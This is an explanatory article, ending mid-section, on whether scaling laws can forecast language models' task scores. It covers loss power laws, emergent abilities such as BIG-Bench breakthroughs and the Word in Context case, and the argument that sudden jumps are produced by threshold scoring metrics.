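# Can scaling laws predict how AI models perform on tasks?

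## What would it mean to predict a benchmark score from scale?

A scaling law is an equation that relates a machine-learning model's performance to the resources its developers used, such as computation and data. Researchers fit the equation to results from small, cheap models and use it to predict how a much larger model should perform. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the best-established scaling laws predict how well a model predicts text. But people who build, buy or regulate these systems mostly want to know how well a model will solve mathematics problems, write programs or answer questions about medicine. Researchers disagree about how well similar equations can predict performance on such tasks.

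### Tokens, loss and compute

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers. Current models have billions of them. During training, the model processes a very large body of text, called the training data. At each position, the training procedure compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of that token.

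Loss measures how well the model predicts the next token, and lower is better. The penalty for one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, measured in nats. For example, the penalty is 0.69 nats if the model gave the token a probability of one half, and 4.61 nats if it gave a probability of one in a hundred. The loss is the average penalty over many tokens, usually from text that the developers kept out of training.

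Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule of thumb that is still in use, C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For example, the largest model in Delphi, a suite that the open Marin project trained to study scaling, has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens, which took about 9 × 10^22 operations, or roughly 10^23.

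A given amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a small one on a lot, and the two will end at different losses. For this reason, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced the model Chinchilla, gives an equation with separate terms for parameters and tokens, which a developer can use to calculate the best split. Equations in compute alone, like the one below, rely on the assumption that the developer split the compute sensibly.

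### The power law for loss

The usual equation is

L(C) = a·C^(−b) + c

where L is the loss and a, b and c are constants that researchers estimate from the models they have trained. The constant c is the irreducible loss, the part that no amount of compute removes. Most sentences can continue in several reasonable ways, so even a perfect predictor would pay some penalty. The rest, a·C^(−b), is the reducible part. The constant a sets its size and b sets how fast it shrinks, since every tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by 10^(−b).

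Suppose, with invented numbers, that c is 1.7, b is 0.15, and the reducible part is 1.3 nats at 10^21 FLOP. Each tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the reducible part by about 0.71.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible part | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 1.30 | 3.00 |
| 10^22 | 0.92 | 2.62 |
| 10^23 | 0.65 | 2.35 |
| 10^24 | 0.46 | 2.16 |

The gains get smaller (0.38, then 0.27, then 0.19) even though each takes ten times as much compute as the one before, but they follow a regular pattern. If we subtract c from the loss and plot the logarithm of the remainder against the logarithm of compute, the points lie on a straight line with slope −b, and we extrapolate by extending that line.

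The constant c is easy to neglect because, over a short range, a curve without it fits almost as well. A pure power law drawn through the losses at 10^21 and 10^22 in the table gives 2.00 at 10^24, where the true value is 2.16. By 10^26 it falls below 1.7, which is impossible. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) documents the same mistake on real models, the public Pythia family, where a curve fitted without the constant put the 12-billion-parameter model's loss half a nat too low.

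The equation has a good record of predicting loss. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of GPT-4's final loss from models that used up to 10,000 times less compute. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after training began, without looking at partial results, and it was accurate. OpenAI had trained the small models by the same method as GPT-4, which matters because a change of method can move the curve. Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the documentation of one model in the Delphi suite, reports that a preregistered forecast came within 0.2% of the largest model's final loss, using 300 times less compute than that model's training.

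Still, this is an observed regularity, and nobody has proved that it must hold everywhere. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls it a local empirical model, since different training regimes can have different slopes. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla equation predicts loss less accurately as the compute gap between the small models and the target widens. Predicting loss is therefore not a solved problem, though it is far more reliable than predicting anything else about a model.

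### Why a task score does not inherit the law

A benchmark is a standard test for models. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a set of problems, a way of grading the answers, and a protocol that fixes how the model receives each problem and produces its answer. The protocol is part of the definition because it can change the result. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) compares experiments that used the same task and training text but differed in details such as the format of the questions or the number of answer choices, and finds very different trends.

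Accuracy is the share of problems that the model gets right. Chance level is the accuracy expected from guessing, which is 25% if every question has four options and practically zero if the model has to produce a number or a program. Accuracy on a benchmark generally rises as loss falls, but for several reasons, the equation for loss does not yield an equation for accuracy.

One is that accuracy has limits at both ends. It cannot pass 100%, and on a benchmark with wrong or ambiguous answer keys the real ceiling is lower. At the bottom it does not begin at zero but at chance level. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found that on two multiple-choice benchmarks accuracy curved upwards at low compute and flattened at high compute. A simple power law in accuracy can only flatten, so it cannot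 follow such an S-shape. They also had to remove the contribution of guessing, which they did with the formula

Q′ = (Q − Q_random) / (1 − Q_random)

where Q is the accuracy and Q_random the chance level. An accuracy of 40% on four-option questions becomes 0.2 on this scale, which is a more honest account of what the model can do.

The flat stretch at the bottom is a worse problem than the S-shape because it gives a forecaster no slope to extend. Loss improves measurably between any two sizes of model, but accuracy can stay at chance level through five sizes. Van Adrichem and colleagues report that on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, the Delphi models stay at the noise floor until 10^22 FLOP, and the model at 10^23 FLOP scores 25.9%. Random variation also hides the start of the rise. On 200 four-option questions, luck moves a guesser's score by about 3 percentage points in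 either direction, so a small model that has begun to learn can look like one that has not. Marin notes that below about 10^21 FLOP, the Delphi models' scores remain near chance even while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly.

Loss is also an average over every token in a text, while a benchmark score depends on a few specific answers. Suppose a text of a million tokens contains the results of 100 sums, and a larger model gives these results a probability of 90% where a smaller one gave them 5%. The larger model is much better at arithmetic, but this lowers its average loss by only about 0.0003 nats, which is too little to notice. The average can also improve because a model has got better at punctuation or names, with no effect on the sums. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that, across many tasks, aggregate loss follows a smooth curve as models grow, while some individual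 task scores climb, others level off, and a few get worse, which is called inverse scaling.

Task scores may still be predictable, but anyone who proposes an equation for them has to show separately that it works.

### What a useful task scaling law must do

A task scaling law is a formula that gives a model's score on a task as a function of scale. It counts as a prediction only if researchers state the form of the equation before they see the large model's score and fit it only on smaller models. They also need to say how far beyond those models they expect it to hold, and report its error on a model they didn't use in the fit.

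Stating the curve's form in advance matters because there are many S-shaped curves, and with enough adjustable constants one of them will fit almost any set of points. OpenAI registered its forecasts of GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, before training finished, so it could not have chosen the curve to fit those results.

Predictions should be tested on unseen models because a curve that fits the existing data well may still predict the next point badly. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) gives an example from successive stages of a single model's training, instead of from models of different sizes. It fitted curves to the model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, over the first 80,000 training steps. All the curves explained over 90% of the variation in that range. When extended about eighteenfold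 to the end of training, the curve based on loss predicted too high an accuracy, with an error of 9 percentage points.

*Predict before you train* (2026), which studies models of particle-physics data rather than language, is the best example of a complete report. It fitted a loss law to models below 10^19 FLOP, then trained five more with up to 113 times the largest compute in the fit. It gives the predicted and measured loss for each of the five, and the largest error was 0.66%. Claims about task scores seldom come with this much detail, but Krajewski and colleagues, among the exceptions, give their fitting range, an extrapolation of up to 6.7 times, and an average error of about 2 percentage points.

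A prediction error is informative only when compared with how much the score changed. An error of 3 points is impressive if the score rose from 30% to 70%, but if it rose from 30% to 33%, predicting no change would have done equally well. For the same reason, a scaling law can pass all of these tests on a benchmark where every model scores zero. Van Adrichem and colleagues exclude such cases from their main results because they are trivial to predict.

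### Describing, extrapolating and predicting onset

Much of the disagreement over whether task scores are predictable comes from people using "predictable" to mean different things. Suppose six models, each with ten times the compute of the one before, score 25, 25, 26, 31, 44 and 62% on a benchmark of four-option multiple-choice questions.

A smooth curve drawn through all six scores describes past models. It can be useful, for instance for comparing two training methods, but it is not yet a prediction.

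Forecasting the 62% from only the first five scores means extrapolating a score that is already rising. The rise from 26 to 31 to 44 helps predict the next score, and the main risk is misjudging where the curve will bend. Most published successes are of this kind, sometimes by design. When Krajewski and colleagues fit their equation, they discard every model that scores less than 5 points above chance, because such scores are too noisy. This is statistically sound, but it means their results can't be used to predict when a score will rise above chance.

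If only the first three scores (25, 25 and 26) are available, the task is to predict onset, the scale at which the score first rises clearly above chance. A flat line fits these scores, but so does a curve that starts rising at the next model, or one that starts rising only after another thousandfold increase in compute. A forecaster needs evidence other than the accuracies to choose between them. Concerns about emergent abilities, which smaller models lack and larger ones have, are also about onset. A developer planning a budget can often rely on extrapolating scores that are already rising. But a safety team that wants warning of a dangerous ability before any model has it needs to predict onset, and success at extrapolation gives it little reassurance.

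### How far must a law reach?

In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of more than 200 open research questions, Anwar and colleagues ask what task-specific scaling laws are for. The laws might be meant to forecast performance accurately just beyond the current scale, to forecast it over the longer term, or to provide equations with interpretable constants for comparing learning algorithms. If the purpose is forecasting, they ask, what is the minimum range over which a law must extrapolate accurately to be useful?

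When Anwar and colleagues wrote, the tests they could cite for two leading families of equations extrapolated to only twice the scale of the data used to fit them. They compare this with a standard that Stumpf and Porter proposed in 2012 for power laws in science generally, that a law should extrapolate over a factor of at least 100. They call this standard stringent and suggest that it may be useful for scaling laws for task performance too. They add that "fits" might be more precise than "laws" in some cases, and warn that every extra adjustable constant makes an equation harder to interpret.

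One reason to choose a factor of 100 is that a developer who wants to use at most 1% of a large run's compute on small trial models cannot train any trial model with more than a hundredth of that compute, so the law has to extrapolate over at least a hundredfold increase in compute. A forecaster who already has the results of last year's largest model and wants to predict the next one may need a much smaller factor. For onset, a compute factor alone is not a sufficient standard, because the range must run from models that score at chance to one that scores above chance.

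## Why did researchers conclude that some abilities cannot be predicted?

The idea that the onset of some abilities cannot be predicted took shape in 2022, when researchers compared task scores across several families of large models. A family is a set of models that one developer trained in much the same way at different sizes. These models, such as OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, are long out of date. The researchers mostly used few-shot prompting, in which the tester puts a few solved examples before a new problem and the model continues the text with an answer. One-shot prompting uses a single example. Neither method trains the model further.

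### Smooth loss and abrupt abilities

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, described what they saw as a paradox. Developers could forecast a model's loss, and lower loss tended to go with better average scores across many tasks, which made a large training run a fairly safe investment. But developers could not predict which particular tasks the model would be able to do. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, since seasonal averages are easier to predict than the weather on a given day. They thought individual tasks were hard to predict because each is a tiny part of everything a model might write.

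They gave three examples. On three-digit addition, GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of answers right, the 13-billion model got 8%, and the 175-billion model got 80%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing scores 25%, the smaller models in DeepMind's Gopher family scored below 30% and the 280-billion model scored 60%. Google models that write programs showed a much smaller jump than the one in addition. Their success rate rose very little over a hundredfold increase in parameters, then went from 6% to 13% when the parameters doubled from 68 to 138 billion.

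Ganguli and colleagues also noted that people can give a language model any input they like, so a developer may not learn what a finished model can do until somebody tries it. For example, after a company adapted GPT-3 for a fantasy game, players found inputs that made it discuss any topic. Better scaling laws would not prevent surprises like this, which happen because nobody has run the relevant test.

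### How BIG-Bench measured breakthroughs

BIG-Bench is a collection of more than 200 tasks that many researchers contributed, and Srivastava and colleagues published it in 2022. They proposed two numbers to describe how a score changes across a family of models. Let I be the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the highest score belongs to the smaller of the two models. Let Δ stand for the change in score from each model to the next larger one. In the form that Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, use, the two measures are

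linearity = I / √(mean of Δ²)

breakthroughness = I / √(median of Δ²)

One huge step raises the mean a lot but barely changes the median. A sudden rise therefore gives low linearity and high breakthroughness, as in these invented examples.

| Scores of six models, smallest to largest (%) | Linearity | Breakthroughness |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 5 | 5 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 50 | 2.4 | 50 |

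Small changes in the scores can change breakthroughness a lot. If the small steps in the bottom row were 0.1 points instead of 1, it would be about 500, though the two graphs would look almost the same. By contrast, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) point out in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* that scores of 5, 10, 20 and 90% give a breakthroughness of only 8.5, even though most people would call the last step a jump. Both measures also require the large model's score, so researchers can use them to describe a breakthrough but not to predict one.

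According to Berti and colleagues, the tasks with high breakthroughness included detecting figures of speech, identifying chemical elements and doing arithmetic with modified rules. Srivastava and colleagues also found that the jumps disappeared when the scoring gave partial credit, a finding that later became the main objection to emergence.

### The definition of an emergent ability

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Most researchers now use this definition. In practice, Wei, Tay and colleagues looked for scores that stay near chance up to some scale and then rise well above chance. They concluded from their definition that nobody could have predicted such an ability "by simply extrapolating" from smaller models. Berti and colleagues note that the media often use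 "emergent" more loosely, for anything a model learns without explicit training.

The table lists some of the onsets that Wei and colleagues reported, with the compute of the next smaller model in each family. LaMDA is a family of Google models, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model truthfully answers questions chosen to mislead it.

| Task | Family | Compute of first model clearly above chance (FLOP) | Compute of next smaller model (FLOP) | Ratio |
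|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit arithmetic | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10^22 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 2 |
| Three-digit arithmetic | LaMDA | 1.2 × 10^23 | 2.3 × 10^22 | 5 |
| MMLU, 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 2.3 × 10^22 | 14 |
| TruthfulQA | Gopher | 5.5 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 43 |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.9 × 10^23 | 9 |

The ratios matter because the onset could lie anywhere between the two models. GPT-3's MMLU score may have climbed gradually over a fourteenfold increase in compute, but the family has no model in that range to test. A model can also mark the onset of an ability and still fail most of the time. The GPT-3 model that marks the onset of three-digit arithmetic got only 8% of additions right.

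Wei and colleagues also sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand. They classified 67 as emergent (25 that first rose with GPT-3 or LaMDA and 42 with PaLM), 58 as smoothly improving, and 45 as tasks on which every model stayed at chance. The other 40 fitted none of these groups, for instance because their scores were too noisy. Two of the researchers had to agree on every task they labelled emergent, but they still judged by eye. They listed the chemical elements task as smoothly improving, although it is a breakthrough by BIG-Bench's measure.

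Knowing a task's subject did not help much either in predicting whether it would be emergent. Wei and colleagues expected reasoning tasks to be emergent more often than others, but found no clear trend. Arithmetic and mathematics had a relatively low share of emergent tasks, even though some of the earliest examples came from them.

### The Word in Context case

The best-documented surprise in the 2022 literature involves Word in Context, a test in which a model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. For example, if "bank" appears in one sentence about a river and another about a loan, the correct answer is "no". Random guessing scores 50%.

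OpenAI's researchers reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) that the largest GPT-3 model scored 49.4% when given 32 solved examples. They tried several phrasings of the question, but none worked well. GPT-3 was also weak on other tasks that require comparing two pieces of text. The researchers suggested this might be because it processes text from left to right and learns only to predict the next token. Bidirectional models use the words on both sides of a gap, and denoising training teaches a model to restore missing or damaged text. Either might help a model look back and compare. The researchers thought it would be promising to try a bidirectional model of GPT-3's size.

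They had some reason to think so, since a fine-tuned version of BERT-Large, a much smaller bidirectional model, scored 69.6%. But fine-tuning means further training on examples of the task itself, which GPT-3 did not get, so the comparison does not separate the effect of bidirectionality from the effect of fine-tuning. It does show that small models could learn the task, even though GPT-3 could not do it from a prompt.

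More scale then turned out to be enough. DeepMind's Chinchilla, with somewhat more compute than GPT-3, still failed with one-shot prompting, as did the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM. The 540-billion-parameter version, trained with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, scored clearly above chance, although it also processes text from left to right. Wei and colleagues presented this as a historical warning, because experts had seen a flat curve and proposed changing the design, and then a larger model of the old design succeeded. The result shows that the old design could do the task, but not whether a bidirectional model would have needed less compute.

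Scores were also less flat than this account suggests, and whether the ability seemed absent depended partly on how many examples the tester gave the model. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022), which appeared before PaLM, reports that a 530-billion-parameter model scored 51.25% with one example but 58.46% with several. GPT-3 had reached 55.3% with several examples on the public development set, but Wei and colleagues note that this result did not hold up on the hidden test set.

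Much smaller models can now do a version of this task. Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026), in *WiC is Not WSD*, built new questions in the same way as the originals, because recent models may have memorised the old ones. Without hints or written reasoning, open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 59 and 70%, and two models with 70 billion scored 74 and 75%. These models have relatively few parameters, but training them took a lot of compute. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, one of the models in the comparison, on about 15 trillion tokens, which is roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP by the rule C ≈ 6ND. That is more than GPT-3's compute and less than a third of PaLM's.

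Zhou and colleagues also say the task is hard to score well on partly because its questions don't specify how fine a difference in meaning should count. Many apparent errors came from ambiguous labels or from models drawing finer distinctions than the annotators did. When the researchers listed the possible meanings in the prompt, average accuracy rose from 67.7% to 71.9%.

### Sharpness and unpredictability

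The 2022 papers describe emergence as both abrupt and unforeseeable. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, distinguish sharpness from unpredictability. Sharpness is how abruptly a score rises with scale. The rise is unpredictable if researchers cannot tell from smaller models' results at what scale it will happen or how large it will be.

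A sharp change can still be predictable. Water turns to steam abruptly, but anyone with a thermometer can see it coming. A score could also rise gently from a starting point that nobody foresaw. Researchers therefore can't conclude from a steep curve alone that forecasting is impossible, and they would still need a way to forecast scores if the curve turned out to be smooth. In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, published on Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak similarly argues that even if we could predict a model's loss exactly, we might not know which tasks it will solve that a model with a tenth of the compute cannot.

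### The argument from flat curves

The case for unpredictability can be set out in four steps:

1. On some tasks, every model below a certain scale scores at chance level.
2. A series of chance-level scores does not show where the series will end.
3. So nobody can find the onset by extrapolating those scores.
4. Larger models may therefore bring further abilities that nobody predicted.

Step 1 is an observation, but some of the tests behind it had too few questions to show slow improvement. One of the emergent BIG-Bench tasks, on logical arguments, has 32 questions, so a model that guesses can easily score 7 or more points higher or lower by luck. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) leaves out figure-of-speech detection, one of BIG-Bench's breakthrough tasks, because its test set is small and its scores vary widely. But the same paper does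 find a clear tipping point on three other tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, in tests of newer models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters.

Step 2 is a matter of logic, and step 3 follows from it. But step 3 rules out only forecasts that extend the curve of scores on the same task. A forecaster could use other evidence. For example, the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 solved about half of two-digit additions and subtractions while scoring below 10% on every harder kind of arithmetic, which was at least a hint of what might come next. Wei and colleagues hoped that a better understanding of emergence might eventually make prediction possible, and they did not claim it was impossible in principle.

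Step 4 is a guess about the future based on past cases. Wei and colleagues posed it as a question. They named the 45 tasks with flat curves as prime candidates for the next unexpected jumps, but added that some abilities may never emerge. Ganguli and colleagues drew the most important conclusion for safety, that harmful abilities absent from small models might appear in large ones and be hard to anticipate. Both papers took their examples of jumps from published scores. Neither tested whether forecasters could predict the scores in advance, so the evidence shows that the earlier scores gave no sign of the jumps, but not that serious attempts to predict them had failed.

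### Onset moves, and flat scores can hide progress

Wei and colleagues noted that the scale at which an ability appears can differ between models. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, PaLM with 62 billion parameters scored above chance while GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not, although PaLM was trained with less compute than either. They suggested that the difference might come from PaLM's better training data, which had more code and more languages, and from design choices such as splitting numbers into single digits. Nobody had tested these explanations separately, because training the necessary models would have cost too much.

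The amount of compute at which an ability appears also depends on how the model is trained, so a forecast of it in FLOP applies only to a given training method. Early work on instruction tuning (further training on tasks phrased as instructions) found that it made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse and helped only at around 10^23 FLOP. Soon afterwards, another team got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model of a different design. In *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute*, Tay, Wei and colleagues (2022) briefly continued PaLM's training on a mixture of exercises that included denoising, or filling in missing text. Some abilities that the original PaLM had shown only at 540 billion parameters then appeared at 62 or even 8 billion. Denoising, which OpenAI's researchers had named as one thing GPT-3 lacked, therefore did matter for some tasks, even if scale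 alone had been enough for Word in Context.

The other caveat is that models can improve at a task while their scores stay flat. For six emergent tasks, Wei and colleagues measured the LaMDA models' cross-entropy, which is the loss calculated on the correct answers. Scores stayed near chance up to about 10^22 FLOP, but cross-entropy improved throughout that range. Schaeffer and colleagues later argued that the choice of scoring creates most of the apparent jumps. Wei and colleagues did not go that far, partly because they could not tell from the improvement in cross-entropy when the score would begin to rise.

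They also proposed plotting scores against how well a model predicts ordinary text, instead of against compute. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) does this for six breakthrough tasks and twelve that improved steadily, using perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. Scores on the breakthrough tasks rose sharply once perplexity fell below 8, a loss of about 2.1 nats, while scores on the steady tasks rose gradually. Such a threshold might be easier to forecast than one in FLOP, since loss is predictable, but researchers have to see scores start to rise before they know where the threshold is.

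### What became of the tasks at chance level

Models have since made progress on at least two of the 45 flat tasks. In one, called "navigate", the model must say whether a list of movements leads back to the starting point. PaLM with 540 billion parameters scored 55.3%, while guessing would score about 50%. By October 2022, Tay and colleagues had raised PaLM's score to 67.0% with their extra training, which added 0.16% to its compute. But after that training, the score on a task about ordering events fell from 92.3% to 86.5%.

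The list also included the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. *Claude Opus 5* (ARC Prize Foundation, July 2026) reports that Anthropic's model of that name scored 97.5% on this test, now called ARC-AGI-1. Wei and colleagues were right that a flat curve in 2022 was weak evidence about the limits of later models. But recent models also differ from PaLM in post-training and in how much they can reason before answering, so the result does not show whether more scale alone would have been enough, as it was for Word in Context.

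## Are the jumps produced by the way answers are scored?

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that many of the jumps reported in 2022 come from the way researchers scored the answers. On this account, models get better at a task gradually, but the usual scores give no credit until an answer is completely right. A graph of the scores therefore stays flat for a long time and then rises suddenly. Boaz Barak, on Windows on Theory, compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete jumps steadily higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises from almost zero to almost 100% within a short time.

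A threshold metric gives an answer either full credit or none. Two examples are multiple-choice accuracy and exact match, which gives a point only if the whole answer is identical to the reference answer. A continuous metric, such as the loss on the correct answer, changes with every small change in the model's probabilities.

### How a smooth loss can give a sudden rise

The argument starts from a family of models whose loss falls as a power law in N, the number of parameters:

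loss(N) = (N/N₀)^(−α)

where N₀ and α are positive constants. Unlike the usual law for ordinary text, this one has no irreducible part, which is reasonable for a sum because only one answer is correct. Schaeffer and colleagues use the formula as an illustration, and any smooth decline would do. Since loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, that probability is

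p = e^(−loss(N))

and it rises smoothly towards 1 as models grow.

Now suppose that the correct answer has L tokens, and that the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of getting all of them right is

exact match ≈ p^L

Token edit distance instead counts the tokens that someone would have to change, add or remove to correct the model's answer. If we ignore additions and removals, its average is

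token edit distance ≈ L(1 − p)

A single answer has a whole number of wrong tokens, but the average over many questions follows p closely. For a five-token answer, the formulas give these results.

| Probability of each correct token (p) | Loss per token (nats) | Exact match | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 59% | 0.5 |
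| 0.98 | 0.02 | 90% | 0.1 |

Across the first three rows, p rises by 0.2 at each step and the number of wrong tokens falls by one. Exact match gains 14 points in the first step and 42 in the second.

The formulas also predict the model size at which accuracy rises. Because p^L equals e^(−L × loss), a model needs a fifth of the loss to score as well on a five-token answer as on a one-token answer. If loss falls to a third with every tenfold increase in parameters, that takes about 29 times as many parameters. On a graph with a logarithmic horizontal axis, the curve for five tokens is the curve for one token shifted to the right. In this idealised model, a longer answer therefore moves the flat stretch at the bottom into the range of sizes that researchers test, without making the rise steeper.

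Multiple-choice questions have a different kind of threshold. BIG-Bench's multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model gives the correct option a higher probability than any other, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that on a two-option question, four models of increasing size give the correct option probabilities of 0.30, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.70. Their grades are 0, 0, 1 and 1, while their Brier scores, a continuous metric, fall steadily from 0.49 to 0.30, 0.20 and 0.09. With two options, the Brier score is the square of the gap between 1 and the correct option's probability, so lower is better. But a benchmark averages over many questions, so its accuracy will jump only if many of them cross the threshold at about the same scale.

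Schaeffer and colleagues add two further causes of apparent jumps. First, small tests cannot measure low scores. If a model has a 0.3 probability of getting each token right, it will get all five tokens of an answer right about 0.24% of the time, and it will get nothing right on a 100-question test almost four times in five. Second, developers train few large models, so a gradual rise between two model sizes can look like a jump.

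### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested GPT-3, because researchers could query four sizes of it through OpenAI's service (0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters). They had the models multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. Under exact match, the scores jumped when the answer had four or five digits. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the improvement looked gradual. They also generated more test questions, and on this larger test every model scored above chance even under exact match. Accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as p^L implies.

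Berti and colleagues are not convinced that scoring produces the jumps. They see irregularities in the edit-distance curves, and they object that the claimed match between formula and data has no error bounds or statistical test. They also note that the graph for the larger test uses a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from 1% to 10% takes up as much room as one from 10% to 100%. On the longer answers, accuracy still rises from below 10% for the smaller models to nearly 100% for the largest.

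They are right that the jump is still there. But the larger test would have given a forecaster more to work with, since a small model's score of 0.1%, unlike a score of zero, can form part of a trend. A bigger weakness is that four models are too few to tell a smooth curve from a broken one, and most of the rise occurs across the widest gap in size, a factor of 26 between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters.

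### Counting metrics in BIG-Bench

If jumps came from the model and the task rather than the scoring, they should appear under any reasonable metric. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore checked which of BIG-Bench's metrics ever showed one. They used an emergence score, which BIG-Bench calls breakthroughness. It is the range of a model family's scores divided by the square root of the median squared difference between successive scores. Of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics, at most 5 showed possible emergence for any combination of task and model family. A high score only suggests emergence, so they also checked a list of tasks that Jason Wei, the first author of the 2022 paper on emergence, had labelled emergent by hand. Those cases involved only 4 metrics, and two of these, multiple-choice grade and exact match, accounted for more than 92% of the cases.

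The first count depends on the cut-off for the emergence score. According to Berti and colleagues, it was 100, which they call too strict. Their counterexample is the family mentioned earlier, whose four models score 5, 10, 20 and 90%. The steps between scores are 5, 10 and 70 points, and their squares are 25, 100 and 4,900. The median square is 100, and its square root is 10. The range is 85 points, so the emergence score is 85/10 = 8.5, which is below the cut-off.

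Berti and colleagues suggest that scores between 20 and 100 might also count as emergent, but their example would fail that looser standard too, because its early steps are fairly large. The measure depends as much on how flat the curve was before a jump as on the jump's size.

The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench tasks use the same two metrics. If most tasks use them, most emergent cases would involve them even if the choice of metric had no effect. Schaeffer and colleagues partly address this by pointing out that BIG-Bench often scores one task by several metrics, and that the other metrics mostly show no emergence. They also warn about chance findings. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, which makes up to 88,000 combinations (their own estimate is around a million). A few would probably look emergent by luck.

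A more direct check used Google's LaMDA models, whose outputs BIG-Bench had published. The researchers calculated the Brier score for tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice grade had jumped, and the jumps disappeared. The sample was very small. Berti and colleagues count three tasks, and they see no emergence on one of them, about Swahili proverbs, even under the original metric.

### Producing jumps in image models

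For the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to create abrupt abilities in computer vision, where they knew of no reports of them. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, on a standard set of small photographs. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted the images whose error was below a fixed cut-off, the score stayed low and then rose sharply.

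They also produced jumps in networks that recognise handwritten digits and characters, by giving credit only if a network labelled every image in a set correctly. A network that labels about 70% of single images correctly would get ten in a row right only 3% of the time, while one that labels 95% correctly would do so 60% of the time.

These experiments show that a metric alone can produce a jump in models that are improving gradually. They can't establish that this happened in any particular language model, so the argument still depends on the GPT-3 and BIG-Bench results.

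### Tokens are not independent

The formula p^L treats the tokens of an answer as independent trials with the same chance of success. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that this is false, but say the approximation still gives curves of about the right shape.

However, the formula's predictions can be far off. For one question, the chance that a model will generate the correct answer is exactly the product of the probabilities it gives each correct token, given the correct tokens before it. The error comes from using one average p for every token and every question. Suppose that a model always answers half the questions correctly and has a p of 0.4 on the rest. Its average p is 0.7, so the formula predicts that it will get 17% of five-token answers right, but it would actually get 51%.

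Mistakes can also become more likely as an answer gets longer. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often models completed long, repetitive tasks without an error. If the error rate per step were constant, the success rate would fall exponentially with length. It fell faster than that for all 19 combinations of model and task.

A smooth rise in token probabilities can produce a steep rise in exact match whether or not the tokens are independent, so none of this is evidence that the underlying ability appears suddenly. But dependence between tokens is a serious problem for anyone trying to calculate a future score from p alone.

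### Users often need the whole answer

Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, gives the example of a user who asks for 15 + 23 and wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but partial credit for it would be arbitrary and would tell us little about whether the model can add. Token edit distance is also an odd measure of closeness. Berti and colleagues point out that an answer of 2724 for 4237 + 5487 has only one wrong token but is 7,000 too low.

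The objection is stronger for long tasks, where one mistake can spoil everything. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) turns the formula round to give the number of steps H that a model can complete with success rate s:

H = ln s / ln p

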